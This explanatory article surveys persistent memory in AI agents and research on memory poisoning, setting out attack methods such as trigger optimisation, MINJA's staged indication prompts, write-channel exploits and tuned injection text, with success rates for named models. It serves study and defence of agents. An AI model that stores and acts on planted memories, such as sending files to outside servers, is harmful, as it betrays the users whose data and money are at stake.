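# Persistent memory in AI agents: poisoning, auditing and erasure

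## What does an AI agent remember, and where is it stored?

An AI agent is a program that gives a goal and a set of tools to a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. The model can search the web, read a mailbox, run code or edit a calendar, then use the result to choose its next step. On its own, the model starts each session without information from earlier ones. Developers therefore add persistent memory, which is information the agent stores outside the model's weights and can retrieve in later sessions. For example, a coding assistant can store a project's conventions, and a personal assistant can store the fact that its user doesn't eat meat.

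*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, observes that an agent which resets after each task needs only clean instructions and authorised tool calls during that task to be considered safe. Those conditions are not enough once information carries over, because a note from March can affect an action in June. The survey also found that researchers have put more work into accumulating and retrieving stored information than into governing or removing it.

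### Four places where information can sit

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a paper on erasing agent memory, uses an example in which Alice tells her assistant on Monday that her new door code is 74200. The code could be stored in any of four places, and it behaves differently in each.

The model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns during training. Alice's message does not change them. The code could enter the weights only if a later training run included her chat. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may train on personal users' chats and remembered information if they leave a setting on. Removing the code from the weights once it was there would require machine unlearning, which is a separate problem.

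The context is the text the model receives as input when it produces an answer. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and any memories the program has fetched. It has a maximum length, and the program starts a new context for each session.

The key-value (KV) cache holds numbers that the model has computed from the text in its context. The model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and it weighs all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. This mechanism, called attention, needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer of the network. Caching these lists avoids recomputing them at each step. The cache is normally short-lived, though a provider may keep it for a while in case another request begins with the same text.

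The external memory store holds the agent's persistent memory, which survives the session, in files, databases and search indexes outside the model. *Hippocampus* (2026) describes MemOS, a memory system with names for three of the four places: parametric memory for the weights, activation memory for transient states such as the KV cache, and plaintext memory for the external store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also counts weights and internal model states as forms of agent memory.

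A record in the external store cannot affect an answer until the program copies it into the context. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) compares the context to a computer's working memory and the external store to its disk, since a processor can only work on data that has been loaded into memory. A false record can therefore sit in the store for months before a search retrieves it and it affects an answer.

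### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, reduce the cycle to two operations. Write Mₜ for the state of the store after session t. Before the session, a retrieval step ρ takes the user's request xₜ and the existing store and returns some text to place in the context:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The agent then does its work. Afterwards a write step U takes the old store and the full record of the session τₜ, including what the tools returned, and produces the new store:

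Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Mem0, an open-source memory layer that developers attach to their agents, shows what U can involve. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases, extraction and update. In the extraction phase, a language model reads the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, then lists facts worth keeping. For Alice it might produce "Alice's door code is 74200". In the update phase, the program looks up the ten existing memories closest in meaning to each candidate fact and shows them to the model, which picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or leave the store unchanged. The language model is the memory writer, the component that decides what to store and in what words, and no fixed rule checks its choice.

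Both the lookup during writing and the later retrieval usually rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning (384 numbers per text in the experiments of Ameur and colleagues). A small separate network computes it, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding q and a memory with embedding m,

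similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. The program computes this value for the stored memories and returns the k memories with the highest values, where k is often ten. If Alice asks on Thursday what a courier needs to get into her building, the search can find the door-code fact even though her question contains neither "door" nor "code". The model reads the fact in its context and puts the code in a message to the courier.

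That formula doesn't include who supplied a memory or whether it is true, so a false record that resembles the question scores as high as a correct one. The embeddings are also sensitive because an attacker can largely reconstruct a text from its embedding, as Ameur and colleagues note. They classify embeddings as derived memory, which is anything the agent wrote from sources or earlier memories. A source is an input the agent received, such as a user message, a web page or a tool result.

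### Facts, experiences and procedures

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memory by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences, policies or Alice's code. Experience memory records what the agent did in past tasks and how they turned out, so that the agent can repeat a success or avoid a failure. Procedural memory holds reusable step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows when a new task seems to match.

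An error in a stored procedure can do more harm than an error in a stored fact. A wrong fact is one of many inputs to the model's reasoning, and other evidence in the context may outweigh it. A procedure determines how the agent does the work, which is why Dash and colleagues rate it the higher-impact target. If the agent had learned a routine for receiving deliveries with the door code in one of its steps, it would use the code for every later delivery without anyone asking it to.

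### The main storage designs

Designs differ mostly in how closely the stored text follows the original words. The simplest design stores every message, or turn, and searches them. It loses nothing, but conversations are long and repetitive. Other designs store facts derived from the conversation, which are shorter but lose some detail. In tests by Mem0's developers, answering from extracted facts used over 90% fewer tokens than rereading the whole conversation. Ameur and colleagues measured how often the top ten search results included something from a session that held the evidence for a question. This happened 63.2% of the time when only derived memories were searchable, and 79.5% when the raw turns were searchable too.

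*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores memories as linked notes. For each interaction, a model adds keywords, tags and a short description to the original text, then decides which existing notes to link it to. The model also looks at each of the new note's nearest neighbours and may overwrite that neighbour's description, keywords and tags. A new message can therefore change how the agent describes and finds older memories.

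Graphiti, the engine behind a commercial memory service called Zep, stores memory as a graph. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers: the raw messages, called episodes; the people, places and things in them, joined by facts; and clusters of related entities, each with a summary. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti keeps the old one and marks it with the date it stopped being true. Mem0's graph variant does the same. This helps with questions about the past, but it means that outdated facts remain stored in these systems. Graphiti also links each fact to the episode it came from, and each episode to its facts, which few designs do.

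The present Letta platform grew out of MemGPT, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). MemGPT keeps a small block of text, which developers now often call core memory, permanently in the context. The block holds key facts about the user and the agent's own persona, and the model edits it by calling functions. Everything else is kept in searchable storage outside the context. When the context is nearly full (70% in one setting), the program warns the model, which can then save what seems important. At 100%, the program removes a batch of older messages and has a model add their content to a running summary, while the full messages stay in the database indefinitely. When Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo about details from five earlier sessions, it answered 35.3% correctly with only a summary and 93.4% when it could search the messages themselves. Later models surely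 summarise better, but a summary still has to leave things out.

Because core memory is always loaded, no search stands between it and the model. A false entry there is present in every answer.

Consumer assistants mix these designs. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved items, which the model wrote during a conversation, typically when the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the replacement, a background process that reads across many chats and keeps rewriting a synthesis of them. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip once the date has passed. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Claude instead saves memory as separate topics during a chat and has a second feature that searches old conversations directly, according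 to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

### How much of the memory the model wrote

In most of these designs, the model wrote most of the text that a search returns. Ameur and colleagues replayed 128 sessions of long two-person conversations, 2,795 turns in all, through a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. After each session the model wrote a summary and up to eight facts, which produced 967 derived memories in total. That is about a third of the number of turns, so in a store that also keeps the raw messages, most entries would still be the speakers' own words. In a store that searches only derived memories, such as Mem0, the model wrote everything the agent can find.

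The number of memories depends on how the developer sets up the model that writes them. On two of the conversations, the same model wrote 300 memories when it processed a whole session at a time and 557 when it processed four turns at a time.

The researchers had also planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations. Derived memories contained the exact secret in 14 cases. In eight more, a memory mentioned the subject, such as the existence of a door code, but not the secret itself. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly when run on a bigger set of conversations. A model that is better at writing memories keeps more of what users tell it, including what they may later want removed.

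### Prompt injection

Some of the text that reaches the memory writer comes from strangers. A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, and Dash and colleagues explain that nothing in the sequence's structure separates instructions from material the model should only read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will open while working.

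Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers outgoing invoices to also go to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. It needs only one successful write, through any of the four channels that Dash and colleagues identify, whereas ordinary prompt injection needs the hostile text in the context each time.

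### The lineage graph

By the following week, Alice's one message has left traces in all of these records:

| Record | When it appears | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's message | Monday | a source, with nothing before it |
| Fact: "Alice's door code is 74200" | Monday evening | Monday's messages |
| Daily summary | Monday evening | Monday's messages |
| Weekly profile entry | a week later | the daily summary |
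| Index entries | alongside each record | the text of that record |
| Backup | every night | whatever the store held that night |

The lineage graph links each memory to the sources and earlier memories that the agent wrote it from. Ameur and colleagues use "parents" for the records that a memory links to directly. Sources have no parents. The graph contains no loops because every link runs to an earlier record. A system like A-MEM, where new notes alter old ones, fits this structure only if each rewrite counts as a new memory with its own parents. The descendants of Alice's message are all the records derived from it, directly or indirectly: the fact, the summary, the profile entry and their embeddings.

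If the code were false and had come from a stranger's email, deleting the email would leave the fact and the profile entry in place, and the agent would go on giving couriers the wrong code. The operator would have to follow the links forward from the email to repair the damage. If Alice instead wants to know why her agent sent the code to a courier, an auditor starts from that message and works backwards through the profile entry and the summary to what she typed on Monday. If she asks the agent to forget the code, the operator has to follow the links forward again to find each record that still holds it.

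A text search for "74200" can't replace the graph, because in the planted-secret experiment it would have missed the eight cases where only the subject survived. The graph, however, includes too much. If every text the writer was given counts as a parent, the links show what could have influenced a memory, including many texts that contributed nothing. Under that rule, the average derived memory in the 128-session run had 24.8 parents and traced back to 167.1 source turns.

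Few agents record such links in full, and users see only parts of them. ChatGPT can list sources beneath a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it. Anthropic states that memory entries in Claude remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, and that the user has to find and delete them one by one.

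## How does a false memory get into an agent?

The first attacks on agent memory required the attacker to have direct write access to the store. Later attacks needed less access, and the most recent ones need only a web page or document that the agent happens to read.

### Attackers who can write to the store

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three agents: one drove a car, one answered factual questions and one looked up hospital records. Each agent stored past requests paired with their solutions. For a new request, it fetched the most similar pairs and showed them to the model as examples to imitate. The attacker added a few pairs with harmful solutions, such as braking suddenly on the road. The request in each of these pairs contained a trigger, a short string of words that the attacker expected to appear in a later request.

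The attacker searches for trigger words with the help of the embedding network. Every request that contains the trigger should get an embedding close to other triggered requests and far from ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues express this as a sum to minimise:

−(average distance from triggered requests to clusters of ordinary requests) + λ · (average distance from triggered requests to their own centre)

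λ sets the balance between the two aims. Two further constraints keep the request readable and make the model likely to choose the harmful action. The agent then retrieves the planted pairs when a request contains the trigger. It retrieves normal pairs for other requests, so it seems to work properly. In the experiments, planted pairs made up less than 0.1% of the store. The search returned them for 82% of triggered requests, the whole attack succeeded in 63% of cases, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

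Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the agent's memory. They justify this by noting that some agents use memory hosted by another company, or a knowledge base built from pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. This reasoning fits a reference library better than the notes an assistant makes about Alice. The attack also needs someone to put the trigger into the victim's request.

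*MEMSAD* (2026) retested the attack on a store of 1,000 entries. The search returned a planted record for every triggered request, so a bigger store does not protect against a good trigger. But the attack changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour only 20% of the time when the model answered in text and 48% when it could use tools.

### Attackers who can only send requests

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who types requests and reads the answers. The attack does require all users to share one memory bank, so that a record of one person's request can serve as a worked example for another's.

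Suppose the attacker wants a hospital assistant to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The ideal planted record is an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that looks up B. The agent wouldn't produce that reasoning by itself, so the attacker leads it there in stages:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and appends a false explanation that links A's records to B's. Dong and colleagues call this addition an indication prompt.
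2. The model repeats the link at the start of its own reasoning, as "bridging steps", and then looks up B. The agent stores the question together with this reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a little less of the explanation each time. The agent now retrieves the earlier records as examples and keeps reasoning in the same way. By the end, the stored question looks ordinary and only the reasoning is false.

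When a doctor later asks about A, the question closely resembles the planted ones, and the model imitates the reasoning in the planted records. Dong and colleagues assume that user feedback helps decide whether the agent keeps a record. This offers little protection, because the attacker is the one who gives feedback on the planted records.

On average across the tested agents, 98.2% of attack requests produced a malicious record, and the agents followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of later requests about the victim. That 76.8% average covers a range from 57% for attacks that swapped one patient for another to 99% for attacks on a shopping agent.

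These rates depend heavily on what else is in the memory store. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' requests from 25 to 100, success on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and in the shop. None of those other requests mentioned the victim. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim patient. On GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 62% with an empty store to 6.67%. Their test used only one pair of patients and compared requests by counting differing letters instead of using embeddings. Still, a hospital assistant in regular use would probably hold true records about most patients, so the original figures likely overstate the risk there. A patient or product with no history is more exposed.

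Some agents already have a memory shared between users. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves a whole channel in the workplace chat program Slack and builds up context from everyone's messages.

### Attackers who control only what the agent reads

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over an account. But the agent still reads text from strangers. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can only put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email to Alice. The attacker cannot see or change the memory, alter the system prompt or pose as the user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

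Other studies assume a slightly different attacker. Yang and colleagues let the attacker add text to a single tool result and do nothing afterwards. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sleeper" attack in which the user gives the assistant a document that the attacker has altered. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes text without knowing which agent will find it, and knows the topic of the future question but not its wording.

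In a team of agents, the attacker can be one of the members. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a malicious agent that plants false records in the team's memory of past collaborations. Searches of that memory returned the planted records in 87–100% of cases in the basic setting, and in 51–58% when the team kept only selected records.

### Four write channels

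Text that the agent reads can enter its memory store through four channels, which Dash and colleagues distinguish by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

The first way is through an explicit instruction. If the context contains an instruction to remember a statement, the agent stores it. Developers intend this feature for users, but an email the agent reads can contain the same kind of instruction.

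The second is a standing storage policy. The system prompt tells the model to save useful information, and the model applies this policy to everything it reads, so it can save something without anyone asking it to.

Compaction is the third. When the context fills up or the session ends, a model condenses the history, and what survives goes into memory.

In the fourth, the agent may write down steps as a reusable skill after it completes an unfamiliar task, recovers from an error or receives a correction. If Alice asks it to do so, the write counts as an explicit instruction instead, because her request prompted it.

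### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues identify nine weaknesses, in three layers, that let attacks through these channels succeed. Two are in the model. It doesn't separate instructions from data, which also allows prompt injection, and it can't reliably identify a statement's source when its context contains several. A stranger's claim about Alice can therefore be stored in memory as something Alice said.

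Two of the weaknesses that let false memories in are in the agent's prompts. First, the storage policy is usually vague. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the policy is roughly to save what is relevant or important. Second, the compaction prompt doesn't instruct the model to separate the user's words from a stranger's.

The other five are in the system around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to store it and the write itself.
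- Text from all sources shares one context, so any of it can influence what the model stores.
- An attacker can bring on compaction by making a document long enough, which ensures that the hostile text is still in the context when the model summarises. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a threshold of only 2,200 characters.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own skills treats each run without an error as proof that the steps are right. A harmful step becomes more settled with use, and later steps may come to depend on it.

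The count of nine is slightly high, since Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on skills as structurally equivalent to the missing check on other writes. They list it separately because procedures are the higher-impact target.

### Six kinds of attack

The attacks that exploit these weaknesses differ in what the attacker supplies. Dash and colleagues call an attack's signal strong if its text contains a pattern that a filter could recognise, and weak if the text reads like legitimate content.

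| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | Channel | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An instruction to remember something | Explicit instruction | Strong |
| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | Explicit instruction | Strong |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim repeated in several places, so that it seems important | Compaction | Strong |
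| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement that looks like useful background | Standing policy | Weak |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a task that went well | Standing policy | Weak |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task with a harmful step among the normal ones | Experience to procedure | Weak |

The distinction between strong and weak is approximate. Repetition counts as strong, even though a claim repeated in different words may not contain a command.

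### Why a plain fact is harder to spot than a command

A filter can look for emails that order the assistant to store something for future sessions. Such an order is suspicious whatever it says, because emails rarely have a reason to give one. An email that states a false door code is harder to detect because it looks the same as a genuine notice from the building manager. To catch it, the filter would need the real code or a record of who is entitled to announce a new one. PromptArmor, the best filter in Dash and colleagues' tests, caught 84% of strong-signal attacks but only 43% of weak-signal ones.

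An attacker can go further and make each stored record harmless by itself. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this in *MemPoison* (not to be confused with Wang and colleagues' paper of the same name, which presents a single attack). Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, and they distinguish three levels. At the first, one record carries the whole false claim. At the second, the attacker splits the claim over several records. One message might tell Alice's assistant that the building has a side entrance, another that couriers now use it, and a third where it is. A check that examines one record at a time finds nothing objectionable, and the harm appears only when a search returns all three together. At the third, a single record stays inactive until a particular situation arises, such as when the assistant prepares a monthly report.

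To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues remove memories from the context and see how much the response changes. Let r be the response with all retrieved memories, r₋ᵢ the response without memory i, and d the difference between two responses. The influence of one memory is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

and the interaction between two memories is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

Suppose the attack needs both fragments, and d is 1 when the response changes from harmful to harmless. Removing either fragment gives d = 1, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If two memories have independent effects that add up, Ω is 0. For a dormant record, the researchers compare Δᵢ in the triggering situation with Δᵢ in a normal one. These quantities can't be computed when the agent writes the record, because they depend on later questions and on what else the search returns. This is why write-time checks work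 much better at the first level than at the other two.

### Three conditions for success

Storing a false memory is only the start of an attack. Pulipaka and colleagues define success by three conditions. Suppose the agent reads the hostile text in session t, and m is the false memory the attacker wants. In the notation of the memory cycle above, with s as a later session:

1. Writing: m ∈ Mₜ, meaning that the store contains m, or a paraphrase of it, after session t.
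2. Retrieval: m ∈ ρ(Mₛ₋₁, xₛ), meaning that the program places m in the context for the user's request xₛ.
3. Use: the agent's behaviour in session s follows the attacker's aim and not the user's.

The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(written) · P(retrieved | written) · P(used | retrieved)

If the probability of meeting each condition is 0.8, the attack works about half the time. Some designs make a condition easier to meet. Hermes retrieves memory automatically, loading it into the system prompt at the start of every session, much as MemGPT does with core memory. OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool first.

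An agent can also create a new false memory by acting on an existing one and then storing an account of what it did. Yang and colleagues call this propagation, and distinguish it from persistence, where the original entry survives and is retrieved again. Deleting the original entry does not remove the one created by propagation.

Researchers use the same names for different measures, so their percentages are easy to misread. Dash and colleagues' "attack success rate" counts only successful writes to memory, whereas Dong and colleagues use the term for the final effect on the agent's reasoning.

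### How attackers tune the text

Pulipaka and colleagues tune the attack separately for writing and retrieval, but not for use. For writing, they look for a reusable text that can carry many different false memories. One language model proposes versions, the researchers test them on a batch of documents, and a second model explains the failures so that the first can revise. For retrieval, they reword the false memory to raise its average cosine similarity to questions the user might plausibly ask, and a model rejects any wording that changes the meaning.

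Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems and showed that separate tuning has drawbacks. Tuning the text for retrieval lowered the share of successful writes from 59.4% to 47.3%, because the added search terms crowded out the claim itself. The memory writer also removed some of those terms. A search found the attacker's original text 93.1% of the time when the researchers placed it directly in the store, but only 77.9% after the writer had processed it.

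Their own method, PipePoison, runs each draft through a complete copy of an agent on the attacker's computer, with 1,000 harmless memories as competition. It scores writing (w), retrieval (r) and use (u) between 0 and 1 and calculates three shortfalls:

- writing: 1 − w
- retrieval: w(1 − r)
- use: wr(1 − u)

The three shortfalls add up to 1 − wru, the distance from complete success. The method revises only the part of the text responsible for the largest shortfall. If w is 0.4 and r is 0, for example, the shortfalls are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the method improves writing first even though retrieval has failed completely. Making a memory easier to find helps little until the writer reliably stores it.

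Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, this attack achieved the attacker's aim in 73.4% of cases, against 54.3% for the best earlier method. Without the planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time. The success rate was still 58–64% on agents whose software and models both differed from the attacker's copies. More thorough tuning, using a stricter stopping rule, raised success to 91% on an agent identical to the attacker's copy but lowered it to 46–58% on different ones.

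### Getting past a writer that filters and rewrites

Wang and colleagues focus on the memory writer. AgentPoison's trigger works only if the store keeps its exact words next to the harmful content. A system like Mem0, which extracts facts and rewrites them, can prevent that by dropping the trigger as noise, storing the trigger and the content as two separate facts, or paraphrasing the trigger. An adapted AgentPoison succeeded 72% of the time in a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, but 2% of the time with Mem0.

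Their attack addresses each problem. It joins the trigger and the false content in one statement that makes little sense if split. It uses a trigger that resembles a proper name, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they paraphrase. It also groups triggered texts in embedding space, much as AgentPoison does. With Mem0 and 2,000 harmless entries, one planted memory succeeded in 91–95% of triggered requests across a personal, a medical and a financial agent. The success rate fell to zero without the joining statement. On the personal agent, it fell from 95% to 68% when the trigger didn't resemble a name.

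This attack also needs the trigger to appear in a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could hide it in a page the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose words the user is likely to type. Any question on the right topic can set off PipePoison, which makes it the more worrying of the two attacks despite its lower success rate.

It is unclear how well a selective writer stops MINJA. Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 3–14% for the attack on the memory system Mem0, while Zang and colleagues measured 40–53%. Wang and colleagues delivered the attack through conversation, whereas Zang and colleagues adapted it to outside content that the agent reads, and used different models and fewer competing memories. A low score for an older attack in a newer paper may therefore reflect the test set-up as much as the memory system.

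## How often do planted memories change what an agent later does?

In laboratory tests, planted memories changed what an agent later did anywhere from almost never to about three times in four. The rate depends on how closely the later task resembles the planted memory, how the agent loads its memories and what else the memory store contains. Three benchmarks from 2026 measured these effects. There is good evidence that companies are trying to plant memories in products in everyday use, but very little evidence about how often they succeed.

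### One altered document, six models

For their sleeper attack, Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences (such as a favourite brand), beliefs or personal traits. In the other 200, it was an instruction that would change how an agent uses its tools, such as an instruction to send exported files to an outside server. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, and a judge model then checked whether the assistant had stored the attacker's claim or a paraphrase of it.

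When the models controlled their own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of the false tool instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the preferences and beliefs and 6.5% of the tool instructions. The other four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) stored 89–99% and 67–97%, respectively. Claude was also more likely to tell the user what had happened. It openly refused the hidden request in 41.9% of the preference and belief cases where it stored nothing, while the other models mostly ignored the request without comment.

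These rates depend on both the model and its surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Claude still resisted the tool instructions in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training accounts for part of the difference.

Every model's rate fell when a separate program, modelled on Mem0, selected what to store. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. The program received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so a false claim could be stored only if it appeared in the reply. In a smaller test across all six assistants, the program stored 24% of the false memories when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

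The near-perfect scores also depend on tuned attack text. An earlier attack, which hides the claim in a fake user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and never on Claude when these models controlled their own memory. But it planted 62–79% of the false preferences and beliefs in Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek.

### From storage to action

To see what happened afterwards, the researchers took 400 of the false memories and started new sessions without the original document. Half of the new tasks were on the same subject as the memory. If the memory was a false brand preference, for example, a related task might ask what drinks to buy, and an unrelated one might be a question about tax.

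A memory manager retrieved 90–98% of the planted memories for related tasks and 3–18% for unrelated ones. To measure use separately from retrieval, the researchers made sure the memory was in the model's context. On related tasks with tools, agents carried out or attempted the planted action in 60% of cases for Claude and up to 89% for Gemini. In related conversations, the memory affected the answer in 42% of cases for GPT-5.4 and up to 85% for DeepSeek. On unrelated tasks, no model's rate exceeded 17%.

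The 60–89% range is easy to misquote because the paper describes it in the abstract as how often agents acted on planted instructions after retrieving them, and in the introduction as how often they retrieved them. The results tables support the abstract, but only for related tasks. With unrelated tasks included, agents acted on 33–53% of the planted instructions in their context.

A complete attack has to pass all three stages. The table below gives the rates, as written × retrieved × used, for related tasks where a memory manager does the retrieval. The writing rates differ slightly from those in the full set because the table uses 100 cases for each combination. The table omits DeepSeek because the paper gives no complete rate for it.

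| Model | Preferences and beliefs | Tool instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41.0% | 81.0% × 90.1% × 86.3% = 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% × 95.0% × 61.1% = 58.0% | 79.0% × 98.7% × 83.3% = 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% × 87.5% × 82.5% = 52.0% | 3.0% × 100% × 100% = 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% × 96.7% × 83.1% = 73.9% | 65.0% × 96.9% × 95.2% = 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% × 94.9% × 73.4% = 69.0% | 83.0% × 97.6% × 81.5% = 66.0% |

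Claude's 3% means that three tool instructions got into the store, and the agent acted on all three. Its protection came almost entirely from keeping such instructions out of the store. GPT-5.4, by contrast, stored nearly all the preferences and beliefs but used fewer than half of those it retrieved.

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the gap between related and unrelated tasks to what they call contextual assimilation. A planted memory works best when it passes for useful background, such as a constraint or a habit of the user's. The models often treated an invented health condition or religious practice as a real requirement and adapted their advice to it. This may also explain why instructions to leak private data, which were among the hardest to get into the store, were the ones agents followed most often once in context, in 44–67% of cases depending on the model. A request to send files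 elsewhere that looks suspicious in a stranger's document can look like part of the user's normal workflow when it is in the agent's memory.

The harm on unrelated tasks is less certain. An embedding search over 40–60 memories returned the planted tool instruction for at least 98% of unrelated tasks, even when it could return only five memories. The researchers used this result to estimate complete success rates on unrelated tasks of up to 27.5%, for Gemini. Their estimate assumes that agents use the planted memory as often as they did in about a dozen cases where the memory manager had already judged it relevant. When the researchers instead loaded every memory into the context and measured use directly, Gemini's complete success rate was 7%. The lower figure is more believable, because the search returned the planted memory for nearly every task, whether or not it was relevant.

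### Two agents running the same model

Dash and colleagues used their benchmark, MPBench, to test two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default prompts and memory settings. The 3,240 test cases cover six kinds of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. After each task, a judge model searched the agent's memory for the planted instruction. The agent was then asked something related in a new session, and the judge checked whether the response followed the instruction.

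In the main results, the false memory reached the store in 50.46% of attacks (the "attack success rate"). In 41.05% of those cases, the agent later retrieved the memory and acted on it (the "retrieval success rate").

Both figures are also averages of two very different agents. OpenClaw stored 34.25% of the planted instructions and acted on 17.40% of those, against 66.67% and 64.70% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates within each kind of attack gives the share that succeeded from start to finish:

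| Attack | OpenClaw (stored × acted on) | Hermes (stored × acted on) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives summarising | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| False statement posing as useful background | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
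| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a learned skill | not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |
| Average | 5.3% | 42.7% |

An attack on Hermes was therefore about eight times as likely to succeed completely as one on the other agent. Multiplying the two headline figures would give 21%, which doesn't match the rate for either agent.

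Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the agents' prompts and memory design. Dash and colleagues attribute it to Hermes's more permissive storage policy and its automatic loading of memory. That seems right, but they didn't vary these features one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributes.

Plain false statements succeeded far less often than commands on OpenClaw, but they still succeeded about a quarter of the time on Hermes. Hermes also acted less often on false statements and invented precedents than on commands, probably because a statement is only one input to the model's reasoning.

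For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark presented the hostile text as a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning. Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and the sleeper study gives good reason to expect different rates with other models.

### A single false entry over many later tasks

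The sleeper study and MPBench each test a single session after the attack, but real agents keep working and their memory keeps changing. Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to follow a planted instruction through a long series of tasks.

The benchmark has 155 runs. In 93 of them, an agent completes 3 to 35 tasks in one area: office work, travel, banking or Slack. Another 31 runs mix all four areas, with up to 60 tasks each. The last 31 use the same mixed tasks but first fill the agent's memory with ordinary conversations.

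The planted text usually arrives in the first session. In each area, the attacker has a fixed aim, and researchers can tell whether it was met from the agent's actions or final answer. In banking, for example, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account, and in travel, to recommend a certain hotel. Each task starts with a fresh context, so the planted text can affect later tasks only through memory.

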